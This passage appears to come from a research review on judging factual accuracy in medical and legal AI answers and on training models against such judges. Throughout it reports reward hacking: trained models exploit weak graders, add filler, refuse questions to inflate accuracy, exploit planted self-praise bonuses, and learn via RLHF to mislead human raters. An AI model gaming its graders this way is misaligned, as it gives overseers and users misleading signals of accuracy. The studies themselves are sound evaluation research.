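With the generic rubric, the result depended heavily on which model did the grading. The rubric's criteria include "must be medically accurate", which a model can apply only if it already knows the facts, so the grader works much like a holistic judge. On the hardest hallucinations, the smallest model scored the false answer higher in 47 percent of pairs and the correct one higher in 26 percent. With RubricHub's method, the smallest model did nearly as well as the largest because the rubric contained the facts.

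Specific criteria helped mainly when they stated a fact to check. About 79 percent of the RubricHub criteria for the hardest questions stated one. Removing those criteria lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC on these questions from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 4 to 39 percent.

This experiment was unusually favourable to specific rubrics. Each correct answer was the conclusion of an abstract, and the researchers gave the rest of that abstract to the models writing the rubrics. No such abstract is available when writing a rubric for an ordinary patient's question. A small entailment model that compared each answer with the same partial abstract did about as well as the rubric graders.

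Adding known error types to a rubric also helps, at least when the text contains errors of those types. With a criterion for each type, the grader detected 91 percent of fabricated evidence, 86 percent of over-triage and 62 percent of treatment errors in a HealthBench subset. But it also flagged many real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended.

### Checking the tied pairs claim by claim

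Farrow and colleagues then tested whether a claim-level audit would catch errors that did not change the rubric score. They chose 380 HealthBench pairs in which both answers had the same score, above zero. They excluded omissions and failures to seek information, which a claim check can't find. The audit was a simplified version of SAFE, which checks claims against web search results.

The audit extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7 percent of cases and flagged 87.5 percent of those claims as unsupported. Overall, it caught 78 percent of the planted errors, or about 295 of 380. It did best on error types that are hard to write into a rubric, including wrong doses and fabricated evidence. An invented study is easy to catch with this kind of check because a search is unlikely to find support for it.

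However, the audit also flagged at least one claim in 55.3 percent of the original answers. This is a share of whole answers, while the 78 percent is a share of planted errors, each of which is one known claim. The 55.3 percent therefore can't be compared with the 78 percent as a false-alarm rate.

A checker can produce the second figure while making few mistakes. Suppose that every original answer has 20 claims, all true, and the checker wrongly rejects 4 percent of true claims. If its errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one flagged claim is

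1 − 0.96²⁰ = 0.56

or 56 percent. A perfect checker would give nearly the same result if 55 percent of o3's answers contained a real mistake. Nobody verified the original answers, so the figure doesn't show how many of the flagged claims were false, nor how often the checker rejects a true claim.

The flags on original answers limit how the audit can be used. If flags on the planted claim and on the rest of the answer are independent, about 90 percent of the altered answers would have at least one flag, compared with 55 percent of the originals. A doctor who reread every flagged answer would reread most of the answers, altered or not. The audit is more useful for pointing to particular claims, if the doctor can check each one quickly.

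The 78 percent also isn't a general detection rate. The researchers ran the audit only on pairs that the rubric grader had tied, so the result shows that an audit can add to a rubric, but not how the two compare across all errors. The paired texts are nearly identical, so a false alarm will usually occur in both and cancel out in a comparison. False alarms are less likely to cancel out between answers that a model writes before and after training, because those answers can differ in every sentence.

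### Holistic judges and errors in long answers

A holistic judge doesn't depend on a list of criteria that might omit an error, but it has to find the error by itself. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang and colleagues tested how well judges do this at different answer lengths and error positions. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false statements into one copy of each answer and similar but true statements at the same points in another copy, so that both were interrupted in the same way. A second version of the test used harmful phrases instead of factual errors. Each copy had one insertion per 1,000 tokens.

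The researchers compared two holistic judges, a prompted GPT-4o and the reward model Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally declined as answers grew longer, even though the longer ones contained more errors. It was also worse at detecting errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. Length affected the reward model much less, but the model detected errors near the end better than those near the beginning. The researchers tested only one judge of each type, so these patterns may be specific to these two models.

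Length seems to affect rubric graders too, even in much shorter texts. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in answers from three models, with median answer lengths of 204 to 492 tokens, and the graders caught errors less often in longer answers. The correlation was weak (−0.16), and length explained only 35 to 43 percent of the differences between the three models. Still, discharge summaries and legal memos are usually far longer than these answers.

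The format of a holistic judge's verdict can also hide errors. On the main tasks in *Long-form RewardBench*, GPT-4.1 picked the best answer 74.6 percent of the time when it saw the candidates together and 53.1 percent when it scored each one alone. Prompted judges often gave good and bad answers the same score, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Reward optimisation commonly scores each answer separately, so a judge that can tell two answers apart side by side may still give them equal rewards.

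### Legal judges and unsupported answers

The two recent benchmarks for judges of legal text, both called LegalRewardBench, test whether a holistic judge prefers the better of two answers written by language models. The answers can differ in many ways, and neither benchmark plants errors in them.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question comes with ten passages. In half of the versions, one passage contains the answer, and the better response uses it correctly. In the other half, the researchers removed that passage and others on the same topic, so the better response is a refusal.

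Most of the judges in this study are ordinary language models, and an answer's score is the probability the model assigns to its wording, given the question and the passages. Without further training, two small models chose the better answer more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Gemma 2 2B did so 61.8 percent of the time and Ministral 8B 59.3 percent. Training Ministral on preference pairs raised its accuracy to 84.9 percent.

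Much of the difficulty came from differences in length. In the pairs where refusing was right, the refusals averaged 12 tokens and the unsupported answers 104, so a judge could succeed or fail by favouring one length. Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 22.5 points when the researchers first rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar. Some of that larger gain may come from Ministral recognising the style of the rewritten refusals, since the test pairs appear to include them too.

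These scores are also weak evidence of whether judges notice false claims inside an answer. Of the 1,220 pairs, 957 test judgments about whether to answer or refuse, and only 169 test judgments about how well the passages support an attempted answer. Language models supplied all the labels, and four of them agreed only modestly on support (Fleiss' kappa of 0.38).

The clearest evidence in this study about unsupported answers comes from ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark. When the passages didn't contain the answer, 15 untrained models preferred a refusal to an unsupported answer in only 20 to 36 percent of pairs. Skywork-Reward-8B, a dedicated reward model, preferred the refusal in 2 percent. Training a writing model with such a judge would reward the writing model for answering without evidence.

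A judge can also ignore a statute it has been given. Franzone and colleagues gave Ministral yes-or-no questions about American housing law, each with the statute that settles it. The untrained model preferred "yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions where the answer was yes and on 0.3 percent of those where it was no. After training on the preference pairs, it was right on 61 percent of the "yes" questions and 74 percent of the "no" questions.

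Larger models do better as legal judges. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, which range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. The researchers kept only pairs on which law students agreed with the automatic scores, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better answer 86.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 78.3 percent for the best fine-tuned judge.

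Giving the judge a correct reference answer improved accuracy for all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 rose to 91.8 percent, and GPT-5.2 went from 80.5 to 88.7 percent. One task asks for Article 22 of China's law on family education, and the worse answer is a fluent passage about other duties of parents. A judge that hasn't memorized the article has little basis for choosing between the answers, but a reference makes the comparison easy. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, a reference answer raised accuracy from 75.7 to 82.3 percent, while the better of two methods of training on 39,000 legal preference pairs reached 79.0 percent.

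Writing its own rubric before comparing the answers did not consistently help the judge. GPT-4o gained about one point, Claude Opus 4.7 lost about one, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 80.7 to 71.8 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that these rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity and completeness but leave out the legal points on which the answer depends.

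## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained against a judge

Planting errors in finished answers shows which false claims a judge overlooks. To find out whether training against that judge makes a model write more of them, researchers have to train a model and compare its answers before and after.

Early comparisons of this kind used human raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs, then asked people whether the results were correct. Ordinary training on human feedback raised approval without making the answers right more often, so people accepted more wrong ones. When a second experiment based the reward on whether the answer was correct, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. Most of the harm therefore came from the choice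 of reward rather than from optimising a reward at all.

### A weak grader and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published the most detailed experiment with rubric graders. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on questions and criteria from RubricHub. For each of two subjects, medicine and science, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

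GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed an evaluation panel that played no part in training. On medical answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1 percent of criteria and the weak grader on 82.9 percent. In science, the weak grader agreed on only 75.8 percent, and most of its mistakes were giving credit when the panel did not.

To measure how much training exploited such mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader newly credited as training went on. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected. In the medical run with the weak grader, it rose from about 39 percent to nearly two thirds. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise.

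The weak grader typically gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it inferred something the answer hadn't stated, or when the answer covered the right topic but lacked the specific fact the criterion asked for. The scores it gave kept rising after the panel's had peaked. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 of training, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, which a separate model graded, the score rose from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent, then fell to 27.7 percent. Training with the strong grader brought the HealthBench score to 31.9 percent, and it stayed close to that level.

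The panel is itself a learned measure. Its three members had macro-F1 scores of 80 to 81 percent against medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria. The strong training grader scored 80 percent and the weak one 76 percent.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to choose a stopping point without the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was hidden. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. For the two smaller versions of Qwen, it was narrowest at exactly the point where the panel's score peaked. But the method tracks a rubric score, so it can't detect false claims that the rubric doesn't cover.

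### An accurate grader with an incomplete rubric

A stronger grader reduced undeserved credit but didn't prevent a loss of accuracy. In the medical run with the strong grader, a panel of three judge models compared the trained model's answers with those of the base model, the version before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

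The judges without the rubric graded holistically, with detailed instructions. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave it an overall score. For factual correctness, a 7 meant no detectable errors, a 5 meant one or two minor ones, a 3 meant three or four, and a 1 meant five or more. Their instructions were to count specific false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. They judged each pair of answers in both orders.

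| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges scored the trained model lower on factuality, by 0.55 points (Claude) to 1.11 points (Gemini). On HealthBench questions, where the losses were smaller, the judges without a rubric preferred the base model on 57 percent of the 718 questions that didn't end in a tie. Yet the same training run raised the model's HealthBench score by about ten percentage points, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have considered the run a success.

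The other three runs showed the same pattern. When GPT-5.4 compared the answers without a rubric, the trained model lost more often than it won on factual correctness in every run. The strong grader more than halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

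The content of the rubrics probably explains this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors and unwanted content, carried 8.6 percent. Criteria that required the grader to check whether statements were true carried only 3.6 percent. During training, satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

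Surprisingly, the trained model met the criteria about truth slightly more often than the base model did (39.1 percent against 36.2 percent). A yes-or-no criterion may miss the loss in accuracy, because an answer with one error already fails "contains no incorrect statements" and three more errors don't change that result.

### More false claims, but not a higher error rate

Mahmoud and colleagues also counted claims in the answers to 200 prompts at eight points during the medical run with the strong grader. They wanted to know whether answers that met more criteria also contained more false claims. Pooling all the answers would have been misleading, because hard questions tend to produce both fewer met criteria and more errors. The researchers therefore compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If x is the value for one answer and x̄ the average for that prompt over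 the whole of training, they used

x − x̄

for every quantity, and then calculated the correlations:

| Criteria met | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based, RubricHub | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based, RubricHub | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Presence-based, HealthBench | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based, HealthBench | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

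Answers that met more presence-based criteria than usual for their prompt tended to make more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. The correlation with the number of false claims was weak, at 0.20, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation, and it doesn't show that meeting the criteria caused the errors.

The near-zero correlation with the error rate doesn't prove that the rate stayed constant during training, since it could have changed for reasons unrelated to the criteria. On HealthBench questions, the error rate generally held steady or rose, so factual precision didn't improve and may have fallen.

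These counts have a serious weakness as an audit. The paper's appendix explains the correlations but doesn't name the model or person who extracted the claims, describe how anyone checked them, or mention an evidence source. If a language model labelled the claims from memory, the counts come from another learned judge, which may make some of the same errors as the panel.

Taken at face value, they still help to explain the fall in factual correctness. The trained model's answers averaged about 5,800 characters, compared with 2,100 before training. Suppose an answer grows from 15 claims with 1 false to 45 claims with 3 false. Precision stays at 93 percent, but the judges' factual score drops from 5 to 3 because their scale counts errors. Extra length alone could therefore account for the entire 0.85-point loss.

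The experiment only partly supports the idea that audits reveal losses that judges miss. The training grader's score rose while factual correctness fell, and stronger graders with the same rubric also preferred the trained model. But other learned judges detected the loss when instructed to count false claims. A developer could have found it with a held-out holistic judge and no audit. The claim counts suggest that the problem was a larger number of errors rather than a higher error rate, a distinction the judges' scores can't show.

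No doctor rated the answers before and after training, so the size of the loss rests on the opinions of three language models.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the medical experiment with the same base model and a different grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They also tested several other rewards. Their own, FORK, treats the standard rubric reward as a measure of coverage, R, and combines it with a measure of precision, P. The grader calculates P in five steps:

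1. It splits the answer into units of about one sentence each.
2. For each criterion the answer meets, it identifies the units that helped to meet it. Those units share one point of credit equally.
3. It adds up each unit's credit and chooses a threshold for the answer. Units that reach the threshold count as necessary.
4. It decides from its own knowledge whether each unit is factually correct.
5. It calculates the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

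The reward is

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a β above 1 gives more weight to coverage and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. With β at 1, an answer with a precision of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.44. Suppose that padding doubles its length, which halves precision to 0.25, and happens to raise coverage to 0.5. The standard reward goes up from 0.4 to 0.5, while FORK's falls to 0.33.

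Another arm of the experiment used a holistic judge that compared each new answer with one from the base model, considering coverage, correctness and whether every part was needed. The new answer earned 1 if preferred, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A further arm kept the standard reward but added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring every claim to be correct and every part to be necessary.

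GPT-5.4 then graded answers to medical questions that the model hadn't seen in training:

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision (necessary and correct) | Preferred to base model | Average length (characters) | Factual correctness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 | 4.90 |
| Standard | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 3.77 |
| Standard with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 | 3.76 |
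| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 | Not reported |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 | 4.81 |

The standard reward again led to longer answers with lower factual scores, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' main finding. The fall in precision from 46.6 to 25.5 percent is harder to interpret because a unit counts toward precision only if it is necessary as well as correct. An answer that gave the same accurate advice four times would score at most 25 percent. In one example, the trained model answered a question about coughs and allergies, signed off with "Stay well!" and then began a more detailed answer to the same question. It did this more than once. Such repetition may explain much of the lost precision.

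Adding a general accuracy criterion to the rubric did not change the factual score, probably because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a criterion that nearly every long answer fails has almost no effect. FORK marks each sentence separately, so an answer with fewer errors can receive a higher reward even if it isn't perfect.

The holistic arm shows that training against a learned judge doesn't have to reduce precision. The judge was told to penalise errors and padding, and precision ended slightly above its starting level, although coverage improved less than with the other rewards. This is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the share of correct sentences could have fallen if the share of necessary ones rose, and Ryu and colleagues don't report a factual score for this arm. The high preference rate is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.4 compared answers using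 nearly the same scale for factual errors as the training judge.

FORK's factual score of 4.81 is close to the base model's 4.90, so FORK avoided the loss but did not make answers more accurate by this measure. Its answers were about 45 percent longer than the base model's, so a similar number of errors could mean a slightly lower error rate. Results were similar in a science experiment, where precision fell from 41.8 to 33.5 percent with the standard reward but rose to 45.1 percent with a version of FORK that put slightly more weight on coverage.

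None of these figures comes from a check against outside evidence. GPT-5.4 was given the rubric to judge correctness, and relied on its own medical knowledge where the rubric didn't settle the question. The grader used in training also judged facts without consulting outside sources. In a test on 40 answers, its factual verdicts correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdicts of three leading models, but those models may share some of its mistakes.

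Ryu and colleagues' results also show how much a held-out judge's verdict depends on its instructions. Ryu and colleagues had the judge compare several trained models with the base model, first under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and then under a set from another study. One variant of FORK used criteria for precision that a language model had written for each prompt before training. It won 20.7 percent of comparisons under the first set and 88.6 percent under the second. FORK itself won 68.0 percent under the first and 84.8 percent under the second.

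A developer would have rejected that variant using the first set but released it using the second. Ryu and colleagues left the standard reward out of the second comparison, so it isn't clear whether its large loss would have appeared there too.

### Fixed criteria and biased graders

Two other experiments from 2026 trained models against rubric graders and found that quality fell, but neither measured factual accuracy separately.

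In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72 percent. In a science run, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By then, every answer ran to the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

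As a remedy, the researchers leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the score every time. With about half the criteria left out, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1 percent in medicine and 57.4 percent in science, compared with 28.2 percent and 50.4 percent under the full rubric. The peak scores hardly changed, so the method mostly limits the later decline.

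Both judges marked the same criteria, so neither would have caught a false claim outside the rubric. The closest measure of accuracy is the score on HealthBench's clinical criteria, which also cover completeness and attention to context. After 600 training steps, the model met 50.2 percent of these criteria with the full rubric and 54.1 percent with half the criteria left out. That gain could have come from any of the three qualities, and attention to context improved most.

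In *Rubric Dropout*, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, nobody knew beforehand which biases the training grader had. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced biases deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench questions and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise.

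Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 percent. The score reached 44.4 percent with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 percent with a bonus for blessings. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1 percent. Because the runs differed only in the bonus, they are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations with claim counts. But HealthBench scores combine many qualities, so the lower scores may not reflect a loss of factual accuracy.

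The most damaging bias, a bonus for self-praise, also took the longest to appear. The model began to exploit it only around step 460, compared with around step 68 for the bonus for blessings. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a feature sooner if good answers already tend to contain it, and early in training self-praise was more common in poor answers. An audit halfway through training could therefore find nothing wrong with a model that later gets much worse.

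### No direct test in law

No published experiment seems to have trained a legal-writing model against a learned judge and then checked whether the model's claims became less accurate. The closest studies use rewards based mainly on simple counts or known answers.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for sounding like a lawyer. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, and did not depend on correctness. On 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the model's accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent.

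Most of that fall came from missing answers rather than wrong ones. The model had to end with a line giving its answer, and the share of responses with a usable line dropped from 90.0 to 10.9 percent. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, so they were usually cut off before the conclusion. When the trained model answered, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before training, but it answered only about 35 questions. An audit of factual precision could easily miss this failure.

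Sahoo and Shenk also checked the citations that the trained model produced on a smaller set of questions. Every case name they extracted passed a format test, but they didn't look the cases up in a database, so some or all could be invented.

In Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, the main reward depends on measures such as whether the model predicts the right criminal charge. Smaller rewards, including one for citing statutes that exist, are applied one at a time, each until results on a separate set of questions stop improving. A Qwen3-8B model's average score on a set of Chinese court tasks rose from 64.1 to 77.9 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from an earlier stage, in which the model learned from worked examples, and training with the rewards added only 1.2 points. Court records supply the right answers for these tasks, but a developer training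 a model to write legal memos has no such record and may have to rely on a learned judge.

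## When the claim check becomes the reward

A developer who distrusts learned judges could reward a model for passing a claim check instead. The reward would depend on evidence rather than a confident tone. But the check would no longer be a good test of that model, because training favours whatever the checker accepts, including false claims.

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 16 of them true, and the checker accepts every true claim and 10 percent of false ones. On average it will report a precision of 82 percent, close to the actual 80 percent. Training then pushes the model towards the kinds of false claim that the checker misses, until 3 of the 4 get through. The reported precision rises to 95 percent, but the answer still has four false claims. The checker's 10 percent error rate no longer applies because the model now writes different false claims.

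A model can also raise its score without fooling the checker, since each scoring formula leaves something out.

### Fewer claims, filler and refusals

The easiest way to raise precision is to write less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-14B with several rewards, one of which came from a small model that estimates whether each claim is true. When this was the only factual reward, precision on the LongWiki benchmark rose from 43.5 to 72.4 percent. Recall at 32 fell from 66.1 to 36.9 percent, or roughly from 21 supported claims per answer to 12. On another benchmark, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 37 percent of comparisons.

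Rewarding recall encourages a model to do more than the question needs. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model learned to call chemistry software, and one version of the reward counted only how many of the necessary calls it made. The model achieved 98 percent recall by making about 18 calls per question when about 3 were enough. Half the calls were repeats, and in 97 percent of runs the model used up its allowance without giving an answer. In text, the equivalent is filler, meaning true claims that don't help answer the question. Ryu and colleagues' FORK reward discourages filler by requiring each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct.

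Refusing to answer can pay too. KnowRL, a training method that combines a FActScore-style check with a reward for correct answers, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This exceeds the 1 point for refusing only if p is above two thirds. The accuracy score in the original study also leaves out refused questions. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 short factual questions and found that accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, similar to the published gain. But the refusal rate rose from 10 to 93 percent, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

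### The FactGRPO reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent both short answers and filler with a single formula. Their method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, runs VeriScore on each answer and calculates

r = S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

where S and T are, as before, the numbers of supported claims and of all claims. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and the judge's preference count. In the main version, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so the reward is mostly the first term.

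Writing precision as P = S/T turns the first term into

S / (1 + T) = P × T / (1 + T)

The factor T/(1 + T) is 0.5 for an answer with one claim, 0.91 for ten claims and 0.98 for forty. An answer with a single true claim therefore gets a reward of 0.5, although its precision is 100 percent. This discourages very short answers, but it also gives answers with more claims a higher reward at the same precision, whether or not the claims are relevant.

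Suppose the model adds one claim that has a probability q of being supported. The expected value of the first term becomes (S + q)/(2 + T), which is an increase whenever

q > S / (1 + T)

An extra claim therefore raises the first term, on average, if its chance of support is higher than the term's current value. When a model has little accurate information about a subject, that value is low and almost any safe remark will raise it. A biography with 27 claims, 12 of them supported, scores 12/28, or 0.43. Adding ten true remarks about the person's profession raises this to 22/38, or 0.58. Even if the filler makes the judge stop preferring the answer, the total reward rises from 0.53 to 0.58.

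Chen and colleagues saw this behaviour in an early experiment when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues found similar answers from a model they had trained without the judge term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, this model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The first term scored this answer 0.93.

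### Large published gains

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on worked examples and then with GRPO. They compared different versions of the reward on six sets of prompts, using GPT-4o to judge whether the new answers were better than the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
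| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| First term and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| First term and judge (main version) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three terms (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three terms (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main version halved the number of unsupported claims while adding supported ones, which is much better than simply writing less. The version without the judge term but with a reward for detail had the highest precision, yet GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. Chen and colleagues found that general statements that were true but not very relevant had inflated its scores. The holistic judge penalized this problem but the claim check missed it, so an auditor who looked only at precision and claim counts would probably have chosen this version.

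### Five methods rebuilt

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce FactGRPO and four other methods for making models more factual. They first followed each original study as closely as they could:

| Method | What training favours | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher precision; for non-factual requests, more helpful answers | FActScore of 54.2 on biographies (47.9 published), but preferred to ordinary training in 37.7% of comparisons (51.2% published) |
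| FactAlign | Answers and sentences that SAFE rates well | Released model gained 2.7 points in F1@100; retrained model lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct answers, refusals and supported reasoning | Higher accuracy, but mostly through refusals |
| FactGRPO | The reward described above | Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests (21.2 and 19.5 published) |
| FAITH | Short answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Mean precision rose by 0.3 points (1.2 published) |

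The researchers could not fully reproduce any of the methods. Some of the differences may come from substitutions they had to make, such as replacing FLAME's unreleased reward models.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and compared the results with the untrained model. On about 490 biographies and 250 general requests, only two improvements were statistically significant, both after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision on biographies was 37.2 percent, compared with 28.3 percent for the untrained model, but its biographies averaged only three words and 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342, a small gain that, as noted earlier, depends on the choice of K.

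Refusals can make a model look more accurate on short questions. FLAME's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1 to 21.5 percent, but it attempted fewer, and its share of correct answers across all questions fell from 3.4 to 3.2 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for FactGRPO and 25 for FAITH.

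### How much filler the training caused

Amatya and colleagues found filler in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies from each method that wrote long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests. The true drops are probably smaller, because a language model decided which claims were irrelevant. Where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed the model's decision for 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed.

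FactGRPO's reward was higher for biographies with more filler, as the algebra predicts, but this doesn't show that this training run taught the model to write filler. About 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained some, which is at the low end of the range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision on biographies by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 points for the untrained model. On general requests, the drop was larger for FactGRPO (15.3 points) than for the untrained model (12.7 points). Chen and colleagues' comparison of rewards is better evidence that training can produce filler, because GPT-4o's preference fell when they rewarded detail without relevance.

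The study also can't show whether the large published gains are real. To compare the methods on a common model, the researchers trained a single 8-billion-parameter model once with each method, adjusting small add-on modules instead of the whole model. The FactGRPO run had 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the run provides little evidence about what happens when a model optimises the reward fully.

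### Clinical notes scored against a conversation

Filler is harder to exploit when the evidence source is a single document. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Their reward comes from DocLens, a claim-checking method that they ran with GPT-4o:

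1. GPT-4o lists the claims in the conversation once, before training.
2. The model writes three notes for the conversation, and GPT-4o splits each note into claims.
3. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports.
4. Recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains.
5. The reward is ten times the F1 score of precision and recall.

Unlike recall at K, this recall falls when a note leaves out something on the list. A general fact about blood pressure doesn't raise the score unless it came up in the conversation. The model can still raise its score by including trivial details from the list, since every claim has equal weight.

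On new conversations from the dataset used for training, precision rose from 84.4 to 89.9 percent and recall from 64.6 to 69.2 percent. On ACI-Bench, a separate dataset, precision rose from 88.6 to 90.8 percent and recall from 65.2 to 69.7 percent. But DocLens produced these scores as well as the rewards, and the model's instructions stated that its notes would be graded by F1 score and that its goal was to maximise that score. The results show that the gains in DocLens scores carry over to new conversations, but they don't show that those scores are accurate.

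Jhaveri and colleagues also used GPT-5 to compare notes from before and after training. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity and counted fewer hallucinations in them. The abstract reports that it also preferred them for factuality, but the results section describes the two sets as almost equal in factuality. The study reports no clinician review, so the clearest gain outside DocLens is in completeness, as judged by another language model.

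### Legal citations

A program can check whether a cited statute exists, which makes citation authenticity an attractive reward. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues published a test of one such reward, taken from the training method described earlier. The reward measures the share of an answer's statute citations that are authentic. For each citation, a program finds the most similar text in a database of real statutes, then checks the name, number and quoted wording. An answer with no citations gets zero.

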